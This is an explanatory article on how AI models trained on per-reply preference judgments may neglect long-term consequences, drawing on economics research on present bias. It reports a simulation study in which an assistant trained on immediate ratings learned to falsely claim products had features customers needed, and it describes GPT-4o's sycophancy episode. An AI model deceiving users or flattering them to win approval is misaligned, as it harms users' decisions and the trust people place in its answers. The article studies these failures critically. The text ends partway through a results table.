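# Judging AI replies one at a time: present bias and the neglect of consequences over long interactions

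## How assistants are trained on judgments of single replies

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of writing how to continue text. Their makers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. In part of this further training, a person or another AI model compares two possible replies to the same message and picks the better one. Some researchers argue that this method produces assistants that please people in the moment but serve them poorly over weeks or months. Economists call a similar failing in people present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever comes now compared with everything later.

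Suppose someone hoping for a relationship tells an assistant that the other person has taken two days to answer a message. The assistant could reassure the user that the other person is probably busy and that there is no reason to overthink it. Or it could ask what else has happened lately, and whether the user would rather know where they stand. At that moment, most people would prefer the reassurance. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) outline this case in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, and grant that the comforting reply need not be wrong. The harm comes from repetition. If the user asks again every few days and gets the same comfort, then after a month they have had ten pleasant exchanges, none of which looks bad enough for anyone to mark down, and still have not faced the question of where they stand.

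### From a choice between two replies to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made such judgments central. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts (messages to the model), and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's replies to the same prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, with a preferred reply in each, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict these preferences. Finally, OpenAI used the second model to adjust the first.

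The second model is the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, r. Training fits these numbers to the judges' choices by means of the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Say the reassuring reply A scores 1.5 and the questioning reply B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a judge will choose A. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. If the judge chooses A, the training penalty is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the judge chooses B, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Over many comparisons, the gap settles roughly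 where the predicted share matches the share of judges who pick A. The score therefore reflects how reliably judges prefer a reply to the alternatives, and it measures benefit to the user only to the extent that the judges' choices do.

Developers then train the assistant itself, which researchers call a policy (a rule that selects a reply given the conversation so far). The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point so that it does not drift into odd text that happens to score well.

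This last step can greatly sharpen a mild preference. Suppose A and B are the only possible replies and the starting model gives them equally often. The policy that best trades score against penalty then gives A with odds of e^((r(A) − r(B))/β) to 1. With β = 1, it gives A 73% of the time, which is the judges' own split. With β = 0.2, it gives A more than 99% of the time and almost never gives B, which about a quarter of judges would have chosen.

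### A choice with no later states

Reinforcement learning grew up around longer problems. An agent acts, its surroundings change, it acts again, and the aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], summed over T steps

Here, s is the state of the surroundings, a is the action, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. T is the horizon, the number of steps that count. In the usual form of RLHF, as Lambert lays it out, T equals 1. The state is a prompt, the action is the entire reply, and no later step counts.

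Ouyang and colleagues call their training set-up a "bandit environment". It presents a random customer prompt, takes the model's reply, returns a reward and ends the episode. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on what the model just wrote. This is technically a contextual bandit, which means a choice in a known context with one payoff and no later states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same set-up as having no state space and no transition function (a rule for how one situation leads to another).

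*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on longer exchanges, treats a conversation as a series of turns, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's reply. The user's goals and circumstances form a state, the reply alters that state, and the user's next message depends on the altered state. The natural aim is then to maximize the expected sum u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T, where T is the number of turns and each u is the value of one turn. When T is 1, this reduces to a bandit problem. A bandit model can't represent the fact that Monday's reassurance is part of the reason for the anxious user's message on Thursday.

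### What the judge sees

The judge may well see more than one message, because a prompt can contain a long conversation. Lambert describes data collection in which people choose a reply at every turn and the conversation continues from the chosen one. Trainers commonly split such a conversation into many separate problems, each with the earlier turns as context. But the judge doesn't see the user's next message or learn whether the user took the advice or how things turned out for the other people involved.

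The judge is often also a stranger to the user. The InstructGPT contractors mostly compared replies to other people's messages, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the contractors may have misread what some users wanted. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Earlier in the project they had also rated whether a reply was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because it required "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". The contractors instead noted features of the text itself, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. OpenAI's difficulty was with the many ways customers might use a text, not with slow harm to a reader, but judging either requires guessing at something the reply does not contain.

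A judge can guess at a reply's later effects, and guess well. A contractor who suspects that reassurance will feed a habit may choose the questioning reply, and that choice enters the Bradley-Terry formula like any other. The single-reply format limits what judges know. How much weight they give to the consequences they can foresee is a separate empirical question.

Users also judge replies through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath them, which Lambert counts among the most common ways to collect feedback from a product in use. The user rates one reply without seeing an alternative. Users know their own lives better than a contractor does, which should help them judge, but they too usually press the button before seeing much of what follows from the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding thumbs data as a reward signal in an update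 to its model GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic (too ready to agree with users or affirm them). The company still considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it found that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

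### Practice in 2026

Developers no longer rely only on human comparisons. AI models do much of the judging, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one from an AI judge less than a cent. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, pioneered a version called Constitutional AI, in which a model decides which of two replies better fits a principle from a written list. A related technique gives the AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge, because a computer can check whether an answer is right or satisfies a constraint. In the final stage of training its model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek combined rewards from such checks with reward models based on preferences. Researchers have also devised ways to train on full conversations, modeled as states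 and transitions, as in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024).

Most of these additions change who judges or by what standard, but not when the judgment is made. An AI model that compares two replies makes the same kind of judgment as a contractor does. A written principle can instruct the model to consider the user's long-term interest, but its judgment is still based only on the conversation so far and the reply. Checkable rewards differ more, because they measure a result rather than how much someone likes it. An AI agent can even be rewarded for how a long programming task ends. But the results a computer can check are mostly in mathematics and code, and no such test exists for whether a person who asked about a friendship is glad of the advice a month later.

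Outsiders cannot work out how much of an assistant's behavior comes from each source. OpenAI lists the questions behind its reward signals (whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behavior, and liked by users) and stresses that their relative weights shape the result, but it does not give the weights. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This suggests that the data still matters to them, but does not show how much.

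### The argument in four premises

Two papers from 2026 set out the case against this kind of training. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, use the phrase "alignment myopia" for a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. Anderson and colleagues make a similar case about assistants that give personal advice. Neither paper numbers its premises, but the argument they share needs four:

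1. Much of the training signal comes from per-response judgments, that is, comparisons or ratings of a single reply, made before anyone knows its consequences.
2. These judgments give delayed consequences too little weight.
3. Training passes the neglect on to the assistant.
4. Over many turns the costs add up, and users do not correct them.

All four conditions have to hold for harm to result. Judges could compare single replies without harm if they foresaw the consequences and weighed them properly. Neglecting the consequences would also not matter much if other reward signals outweighed the effect, or if users noticed it and asked for franker answers.

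Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, focus mainly on the harms. They cover thinking, relationships, emotion, and a person's identity and sense of agency. In each area they contrast a benefit that a rating would capture, such as a task finished quickly or a feeling of relief, with a loss that appears only after long use, such as a weakened skill or less patience with other people. They also worry about society at large, since people who no longer work things out for themselves may add less to common knowledge. They use recommender systems, the software that selects posts and videos for a feed, to show that measuring over a longer period helps little if the measure is wrong. Early versions aimed at clicks. Platforms later adopted longer-term measures, but these were mostly retention and continued use, which an addictive product also scores well on.

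They say that present training methods may enable or worsen the harms they review, but they do not hold those methods solely responsible. They also acknowledge that long-run outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviors, because so much else goes on in a user's life. For example, a finding that heavy users of an assistant become lonelier would not show whether preference training contributed.

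Anderson et al. argue that training relies on approval of the latest reply because that signal is plentiful, while evidence of regret or progress toward a goal is late, rare and noisy. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a late result. Anderson et al. add that usage-based pricing and retention targets push training in the same direction. That is plausible, but it also provides a rival explanation, since a company that wants people to keep chatting could end up with an over-pleasing assistant even if its judges fully considered long-term consequences.

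Their claim is also narrower than Denton's. They think immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding, summarizing and looking things up, and they ask only that companies offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. The user would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. They answer the objection that such an assistant would moralize by saying that nobody has to switch it on and users could always overrule it, though they admit that defaults and labels steer people too. They accept that following up with users for weeks gives noisy data and could intrude on privacy, but reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which shapes people's lives without any audit. Another objection is that better product design would be enough, with no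 change in training. They reply that a model trained for approval will keep undermining the design features around it, but this repeats their third premise and needs its own evidence.

Both papers synthesize existing work, and neither reports a new test of the argument. They cite several of the same studies, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings. They offer the least direct support for the claim that users fail to correct the downsides. Anderson and colleagues mention that users complained when an assistant became too affirming and again when it turned cold. Users evidently do push back at times, though not always in favor of the franker assistant that both papers advocate.

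## Present bias, naive and sophisticated planning, and dynamic consistency

The case against judging replies one at a time assumes that people neglect delayed consequences and do not correct for this later. Economists have studied both tendencies since the 1950s, and their models make it possible to calculate when a small bias does serious damage and whether knowing about the bias protects a person from it.

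### Why people abandon their own plans

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years in whatever way seems best today. He concluded that people who are free to reconsider such a plan generally won't keep to it, even if their tastes and means turn out exactly as foreseen.

People can weight a future event by its date or by how soon it will come. Someone may look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, and that reason is as good in January as in August. But they may also care more about the champagne simply because the day is getting closer. If the weight they give it depends on how far away the day is, that weight will change as time passes.

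Suppose that in 1956 a person gives a weight of 1 to that year, 0.5 to 1957 and 0.45 to 1958. The weight on 1958 is 90% of the weight on 1957, so the person plans to spend almost as much in 1958 as in 1957. When 1957 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and 1958 has a weight of 0.5. The person now wants to spend far more in 1957 than they had planned, although they have learned nothing new.

If the weights fall by the same proportion with each further year, a person still prefers their earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out. This property is called dynamic consistency. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, for example, 1958 counts for 90% as much as 1957 whether the person is choosing in 1956 (0.81/0.9) or in 1957 (0.9/1). This is exponential discounting, and Strotz proved that within his model no other way of discounting by distance in time makes plans dynamically consistent.

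People who discount in other ways may never notice the problem, and then they keep making plans and breaking them. Those who do notice can use precommitment, which means restricting their later choices or arranging a penalty for straying from the plan. Strotz mentions savings schemes that people join despite poor returns, and admits to taking a nine-month academic salary in twelve installments, although this meant forgoing interest on the money. People who notice the problem can also use consistent planning, which means ruling out every plan they know they would not follow and choosing the best of the rest.

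Precommitment looks so useful that Strotz thought its rarity needed explaining. His explanation was that people don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

### Present bias in two numbers

Most later work uses a simpler set of weights, which Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 and Laibson took up in the 1990s. The value of a course of action, seen from the moment of choice, is:

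U = u(now) + β × [ δ u(1 period later) + δ² u(2 periods later) + … ]

Here, u is the benefit or cost felt in a given period, and δ (delta) is an ordinary exponential discount factor. β (beta) lies between 0 and 1 and reduces everything that is not immediate by the same proportion. If β is 1, the formula is plain exponential discounting, and if β is below 1, the person has present bias. Because β applies equally to tomorrow and to next year, it does not affect a choice between two future dates until one of them becomes the present.

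For example, a student might do homework with an AI assistant on ten evenings and each evening ask for either a full solution or a hint. The solution is worth 6 now and 0 later, because it gets the work done in minutes but has no later benefit. The hint is worth 2 now, because the student still has to struggle with the problem, and 6 later, because the student has learned something. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the student halves the value of anything that is not immediate and otherwise treats all dates alike.

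| When the student compares | Full solution | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| That evening | 6 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 |
| A day ahead | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 4 |
| Over ten evenings, with equal weight on every date | 60 | 80 |

The student prefers the hint a day ahead but the solution on the evening itself. Heavy discounting alone would not produce this switch. If β were 1 and δ were 0.5, and the benefit of the hint came the next day, the solution would be worth more than the hint both on the evening (6 to 5) and the day before (3 to 2.5). Such a student would be impatient but consistent, and would never have planned to take hints.

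The outcome over the ten evenings depends on what the student expects to do later. A naive student has present bias but wrongly believes they will be free of it from tomorrow. On the first evening this student takes the solution and intends to take hints on the other nine, which would bring a total of 6 + 9 × 8 = 78. But the comparison is again 6 against 5 on each later evening, so the student takes the solution every time and ends up with 60, without ever having decided to take ten solutions.

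A sophisticated student has the same bias but predicts it correctly. In this example, the prediction doesn't help. Tonight's choice has no effect on tomorrow's, so the student knows they will take the solution tomorrow whatever they do now, and they still prefer to take it tonight. They also end up with 60, as they expected.

The sophisticated student, however, has a reason to want a commitment device. Suppose the assistant has a lock that limits it to hints for ten evenings and that the student cannot switch off. The day before it starts, the student values ten hints at 40 and ten solutions at 30, and so would give up as much as 10 units of immediate enjoyment to have the lock. On the first evening, a lock that takes effect at once is worth 8, because the student loses 1 that night and gains 1 on each of the next nine. A lock that begins the next day is worth 9. Strotz had noticed this preference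 in everyday life, where resolutions tend to begin "I resolve, starting next". The naive student would give up nothing for any of these locks, because they expect to choose hints from tomorrow anyway.

Uncertainty can eliminate the gain from the lock. If the homework is due within the hour on one of the ten evenings, the full solution might be worth 30 that evening. The student then gets 9 × 6 + 30 = 84 without the lock and only 80 with it. A sophisticated student who expects one such evening will not turn on the lock.

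### When awareness helps and when it hurts

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) showed in *Doing It Now or Later* that people who know their own weakness can do worse than people who don't, depending on whether the unpleasant or the pleasant part of an activity comes first. Their two main examples use the same four films, which a cinema shows on successive Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the person, in that order, and β is again 0.5.

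In the first example the person has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever week they choose, so only the loss of the missed film matters. In the second example the person has a coupon for one film and can't afford another.

| | Writes the report (cost comes first) | Uses the coupon (reward comes first) |
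|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Week 1, missing the film worth 3 | Week 4, seeing the film worth 13 |
| Naive | Week 4, missing the film worth 13 | Week 3, seeing the film worth 8 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2, missing the film worth 5 | Week 1, seeing the film worth 3 |

The naive person gives future losses half weight. In the first week, they put off the report because a loss of 3 today feels worse than a loss of 5 next week, which counts as 2.5. In the second week, 5 feels worse than 4 (half of 8), and in the third, 8 feels worse than 6.5 (half of 13). Each time they expect to write the report the following Saturday, and they end up having to write it on the last Saturday and miss the best film.

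The sophisticated person reasons backward. They would put the report off again in the third week, so waiting in the second week means waiting until the fourth, a loss that feels like 6.5. Missing the film worth 5 is better, so they write the report in the second week. They can foresee this in the first week and therefore safely put the report off once. Because they anticipate their own delays, they lose 8 units less than the naive person.

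With the coupon, the same backward reasoning leads to a bad result. In week 3 the sophisticated person would take the film worth 8, because the later one worth 13 feels like only 6.5. Knowing this in week 2, they would take the film worth 5, because the week 3 film feels like only 4. Knowing that in week 1, they use the coupon on the film worth 3, because the week 2 film feels like only 2.5. The naive person does better because they pass up the first two films in the false belief that they will hold out for the last, and so they see the film worth 8 in week 3. The sophisticated person would gladly commit to waiting for the last film if they could, since even in week 1 it feels like 6.5.

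O'Donoghue and Rabin also asked how much harm a very slight bias can do. They measured harm from the viewpoint of an imaginary earlier date, when the person has nothing to decide and weights all later periods equally. Whether that viewpoint should override the person's view in the moment is a question of values. When costs come first, a naive person can suffer a large loss however close β is to 1, because they always expect to postpone only once more. Suppose β is 0.95 and the effort a chore takes grows by 4% a week. Doing it next week always feels slightly easier than doing it today (0.95 × 1.04 = 0.988), so the naive person keeps waiting, and after a year the chore takes almost eight times as much effort. A sophisticated person correctly predicts when they will do the chore, and would accept a delay only if it raised the effort by no more than about 5%. When rewards come first, the sophisticated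 person is the one who can lose heavily from a slight bias, through the same kind of unraveling as in the coupon example.

These results hold for something a person does exactly once, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that they can easily change when the person does it twice. Say three films are worth 6, 11 and 21. A sophisticated person with one coupon uses it in the first week. With two coupons, and a rule of one film a week, the same person waits and sees the second and third films. Skipping the first film means one coupon must be kept until the third week, so waiting acts as a commitment device. The naive person with two coupons sees the first two films and misses the best one. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect behavior to vary in similar ways with addictive goods, where a sophisticated person may abstain because they know they could not keep to a moderate amount.

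In the homework example, the reward comes first, but there is no single coupon to use and no deadline, so awareness made no difference to the student's choices. Users who realize that they rely too much on quick answers or reassurance may be in the same position. They can understand the problem fully and keep doing it, unless restraint today makes restraint tomorrow easier or they have some way to commit themselves in advance.

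O'Donoghue and Rabin grant that naive people might learn from experience, but doubt that it is simple. People can know that they tend to be too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

### How strong the bias is

Early experiments mostly offered people a choice between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) explains why this is a poor test of present bias. A person who prefers cash today may doubt that the experimenter will pay next month. People can also save and borrow, so they need not spend money when they receive it.

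Augenblick and colleagues therefore used work to measure present bias. Over seven weeks, 102 people recruited through a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, transcribed blurry Greek letters and played parts of Tetris games. In the first week they divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week they divided the tasks again, and the experimenters then carried out one decision from the two sets. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week, so the choices affected when they worked but not when they were paid. Participants assigned about 9% more tasks to a given day when they chose a week ahead than when they chose on the day itself. The same people showed almost no present bias in a parallel set of choices about money. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimates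 of β from the published version of the experiment as 0.89 for effort and 0.99 for money.

Two reviews of the wider literature find a similar gap. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting of striking results, they estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The bias over money is small but probably real. The bias was strongest for goods that people consume directly, weaker for effort, and weakest for money. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, looked at 220 estimates from 28 articles that all used one method, in which people divide a budget between two dates. They also found present bias on average, and the type of reward explained more of the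 variation than anything else. But the difference between types of reward shrank once they corrected for selective reporting, so its exact size is less certain than the newer review might suggest.

Estimates of present bias also depend on the experiment's method. Researchers usually ask participants for many decisions and carry out one at random, so each has only a small chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) compared this practice with a version in which participants were certain to do the work they had chosen. The estimated β was 0.895, a typical figure, when a choice had a 10% chance of being carried out, and 0.281 when it was certain to be. If this result replicates, standard experiments understate how strongly people favor the present when a choice has real and immediate effects.

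On the evening, the student chooses the solution only if 6 is greater than 2 + 6β, which requires β to be below two-thirds. At 0.75, the average for rewards other than money, the student would choose the hint. More generally, if an option brings an extra benefit g now and a loss L later, a person with present bias takes it against their own earlier wishes only when L lies between g and g/β. With β at 0.75, the loss can exceed the gain by at most a third. A person with average bias therefore makes this mistake only when the gain and loss are fairly close, and each mistake does limited damage, so serious harm requires the choice to recur many times. Some people are also far more biased than the average, and others are not biased at all. In the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, about two-thirds of participants had a β below 1 for effort, and most of the rest preferred to do more work now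 than later.

None of these studies measured how people choose between an assistant's replies. The estimates for consumption and effort are a better guide to those choices than the estimates for money, because reassurance or a finished solution gives its benefit at once and cannot be saved like money, but they come from choices about snacks and typing tasks.

### How much of it people foresee

Researchers measure foresight by asking people to predict their own later choices. From these predictions, they estimate β̂ (beta-hat), the β that people expect to have in the future. A fully naive person has a β̂ of 1, and a fully sophisticated person has a β̂ equal to their true β.

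Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks as they chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was set for any later date, which gives a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. When they predicted their own future choices, they anticipated little of this bias, only 9 to 18% of it according to the individual estimates.

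Cerrone and colleagues found more awareness of present bias. Their 80 participants worked online for three days and received all their pay on the third, which let the researchers separate bias over effort from bias over money. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and predicted a gap of 10%. For effort, estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 and estimates of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the assumptions. For money, neither β nor β̂ differed reliably from 1.

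These averages imply that people foresaw more than half of their bias. But when Cerrone and colleagues applied the individual-level method of Augenblick and Rabin to their own data, the share fell to about 26%. The sample was also too small to show how much people foresaw, because the results for effort are statistically compatible with both complete awareness and none. Most participants (59 of 77) did correctly predict the direction of their bias. Most people seem to have some idea of the problem but underestimate its size, though by how much is still uncertain.

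People are better at seeing present bias in others than in themselves. In a laboratory experiment by Fedyk, participants predicting how much work they would do showed almost no awareness of their own present bias, but they expected it of other participants. This is relevant to training assistants, because a contractor might recognize someone else's tenth request for reassurance as a bad habit more readily than the person making it.

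### Limits that people set on their own phones

Transcribing Greek letters for a fee is unlike most of daily life. Of the experiments closer to the use of AI assistants, the largest is about social media. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

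A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily limit for each of their other apps. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Once they reached a limit, the app blocked further use, although most participants could get more time after a delay of up to 20 minutes. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in the last three weeks of the study. People with the feature used the six apps for 22 fewer minutes a day, or 16% less, than people without it. They spent about half of that time on other apps on their phones.

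On average, participants were also willing to forgo $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, and about 58% would forgo at least some money. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 59% of participants chose a device that favored their earlier decisions over their later ones, but only when it was free. The phone study is therefore better evidence that people will pay to restrict themselves, which a fully naive person would not do.

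They were not fully sophisticated either. People without the limits or any other incentive underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just told them their recent use. The error is small, but the reminder made prediction easy, because a person can predict tomorrow's screen time well by repeating last week's figure without understanding why it is so high.

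Another part of the experiment tested for habit. For three weeks, some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they cut 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Such a habit makes each lapse more harmful, because using the apps today increases the wish to use them tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues combined the two effects in a model and estimated that people without self-control problems would use the apps 31%, or 48 minutes a day, less.

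That last figure depends on the model, including its assumption about how quickly habits fade. The study also took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, with volunteers who were younger and more often female than the population. The researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and they suspect that a button in a settings menu would have had a smaller effect.

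*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use in 22% of participants and for more than 100 minutes in 13%, which counts against treating all users alike. The estimated loss was modest, at $4.62 per person over three weeks. The brief stresses that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain a great deal from it. By the same reasoning, a student who takes too many full solutions may still be better off than one with no assistant.

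### Temptation with consistent preferences

Wanting a limit on one's own behavior is not proof of present bias. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption*, explain the same conduct without supposing that anyone's preferences change over time. In their model people care about what they choose and also about what they could have chosen, because resisting a tempting option takes effort. Leaving aside discounting, the value of a set of options is:

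the highest available sum of (long-run value + temptation) − the temptation of the most tempting option

In the homework example, the long-run value of an evening is 6 with the solution and 8 with the hint. Say the solution has a temptation of 3 and the hint a temptation of 0. When both are available, the solution is worth 6 + 3 − 3 = 6, and the hint is worth 8 + 0 − 3 = 5, since the student has to resist the solution to get it. The student takes the solution. If the student decides a day ahead, nothing on offer can be enjoyed at that moment, so resistance costs nothing and the hint wins by 8 to 6. The lock is worth 2 an evening, because it removes the temptation altogether. The student reverses their choice and pays for commitment, just as the sophisticated student with present bias does, yet has held the same preferences throughout. (Some models of platform users make a related split, between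 an impulsive system and a deliberate one.)

The two accounts make different predictions when temptation is weaker. With a temptation of 1, the hint is worth 7 even when the solution is available, and the student chooses it every time. But the lock would raise that to 8, so the student would still want it, to avoid the struggle. Under the beta-delta formula, a sophisticated student who will choose the hint anyway gains nothing from a lock. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Toussaert in which people who expect self-control to take effort may restrict their choices even when they expect to resist. They also cite work by Carrera and others, who made people more aware of their bias and found that this could reduce the demand for commitment. A wish for limits is therefore an uncertain measure of both present bias and awareness of it. Phone users may have been willing to forgo $4.20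 partly for relief from temptation, and not only for the time they expected to save.

Both theories allow a person to choose differently when an assistant's easy answer is in front of them than they would have chosen the day before. They differ over who is worse off when that answer is available. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, an assistant that always offers the full solution makes things harder even for students who turn it down, and a record of their choices would not reveal this. Their theory is less useful for explaining mistaken predictions, because it assumes that people foresee their own choices correctly. It would need an addition to explain why volunteers did less work and spent more time on their phones than they had expected.

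## Impatience, mistaken forecasts, hidden facts and changed preferences

Present bias is only one reason judges may neglect delayed consequences. A judge can also prefer a reply that turns out badly because they wrongly forecast its consequences, cannot see some fact about it, or have had their preferences changed by earlier replies. The remedy depends on the cause. Showing judges the consequences of a reply can correct a bad forecast, but it does little for someone who foresaw them and chose the reply anyway.

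### Four explanations for the same choice

The student in the earlier example does homework with an assistant. On the evening itself, they choose the full solution, which is worth 6 immediately, over the hint, which is worth 2 immediately and 6 later.

Under present bias, the student knows what the hint would teach them but gives everything later half its weight, so they value the hint at only 5.

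Another student may give all dates equal weight but wrongly forecast a later benefit of 3 instead of 6. This student also values the hint at 5 and takes the solution. An observer who saw only that choice could not tell the two students apart, because halving the weight and halving the forecast give the same total.

Unlike a mistaken forecast, a hidden fact concerns something that is already true. For example, the assistant may have guessed at one step of the solution and presented it as checked. A student who plans to study from the solution might value it at 9 but would have taken the hint if they had known about the guess.

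Finally, the assistant's replies may have changed the student's preferences. At the start of the term, the student wanted to understand the subject. After a month of full solutions, they only want to hand something in and no longer care about what the hint would teach them.

The four explanations predict different answers if someone asks the student which reply they prefer at three times: before they start using the assistant, on the evening itself, and some weeks later.

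| Why the student takes the solution | Preference before | Preference during | Preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Hint | Solution | Hint |
| Wrong forecast | Solution | Solution | Hint, once they see the outcome |
| Hidden fact | Solution | Solution | Solution, unless the fact comes to light |
| Changed preferences | Hint | Solution | Solution |

A rating collected later therefore cannot reveal every problem. It would miss a fact that is still hidden, and a student whose preferences had changed would endorse the solution. A rating collected beforehand would reveal the problem of changed preferences but not a mistaken forecast.

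Real cases are harder to classify than those in the table. Several causes can operate at once, and a switch between the first two answers can have an innocent explanation, such as an unexpected deadline. Temptation, as Gul and Pesendorfer describe it, can produce the same pattern as present bias. People also regret sensible choices that turn out badly.

The causes also affect some judges more than others. A contractor who rates a reply to someone else gets no relief from a finished solution, so present bias has little influence on the rating, although the contractor may still favor replies that would please the user immediately. Wrong forecasts and hidden facts can mislead both contractors and users.

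### A shop in which the assistant knows more than the customer

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), reports the clearest experiment on wrong forecasts. It simulates an online shop where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products, such as televisions. Each product has a price and eight features. The assistant can see all of this information, but the customer sees at most the prices and must ask about the rest. The customer needs a particular feature, say 8K resolution, and after the conversation buys one of the products or leaves with nothing.

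This set-up has an advantage over most studies of AI advice, because the researchers know how well each customer did. They score the result, which they call true utility, as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- the lowest price of any product with the feature, divided by the price paid, if the product has it

If two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who buys the cheaper one scores 1 and a customer who buys the other scores 0.77.

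The assistants were two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the judge. In ordinary training, the judge compared two conversations as soon as they ended and picked the one with the more satisfactory service. In hindsight training, the judge was first told whether the purchased product had the required feature. The researchers call this partial hindsight, because the judge is told nothing about the other products.

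With immediate judgments, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average true utility of −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought a product that lacked what they needed. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they did not have. Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, reduced true utility somewhat less, to −0.51.

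With hindsight judgments, true utility rose to 0.18 under both methods. The average rating was much lower, at 0.41 with the reward model and 0.35 without it. In similar simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice, immediate satisfaction also rose and true utility fell under ordinary training.

The training also affected performance outside the shop. On a test of recognizing made-up answers to factual questions, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate judgments in the shop, and 58% after training on hindsight judgments.

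Liang and colleagues then tested the two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant went through one shopping scenario and rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate was calculated from these choices.

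| Assistant trained on | First rating (1 to 5) | Second rating (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
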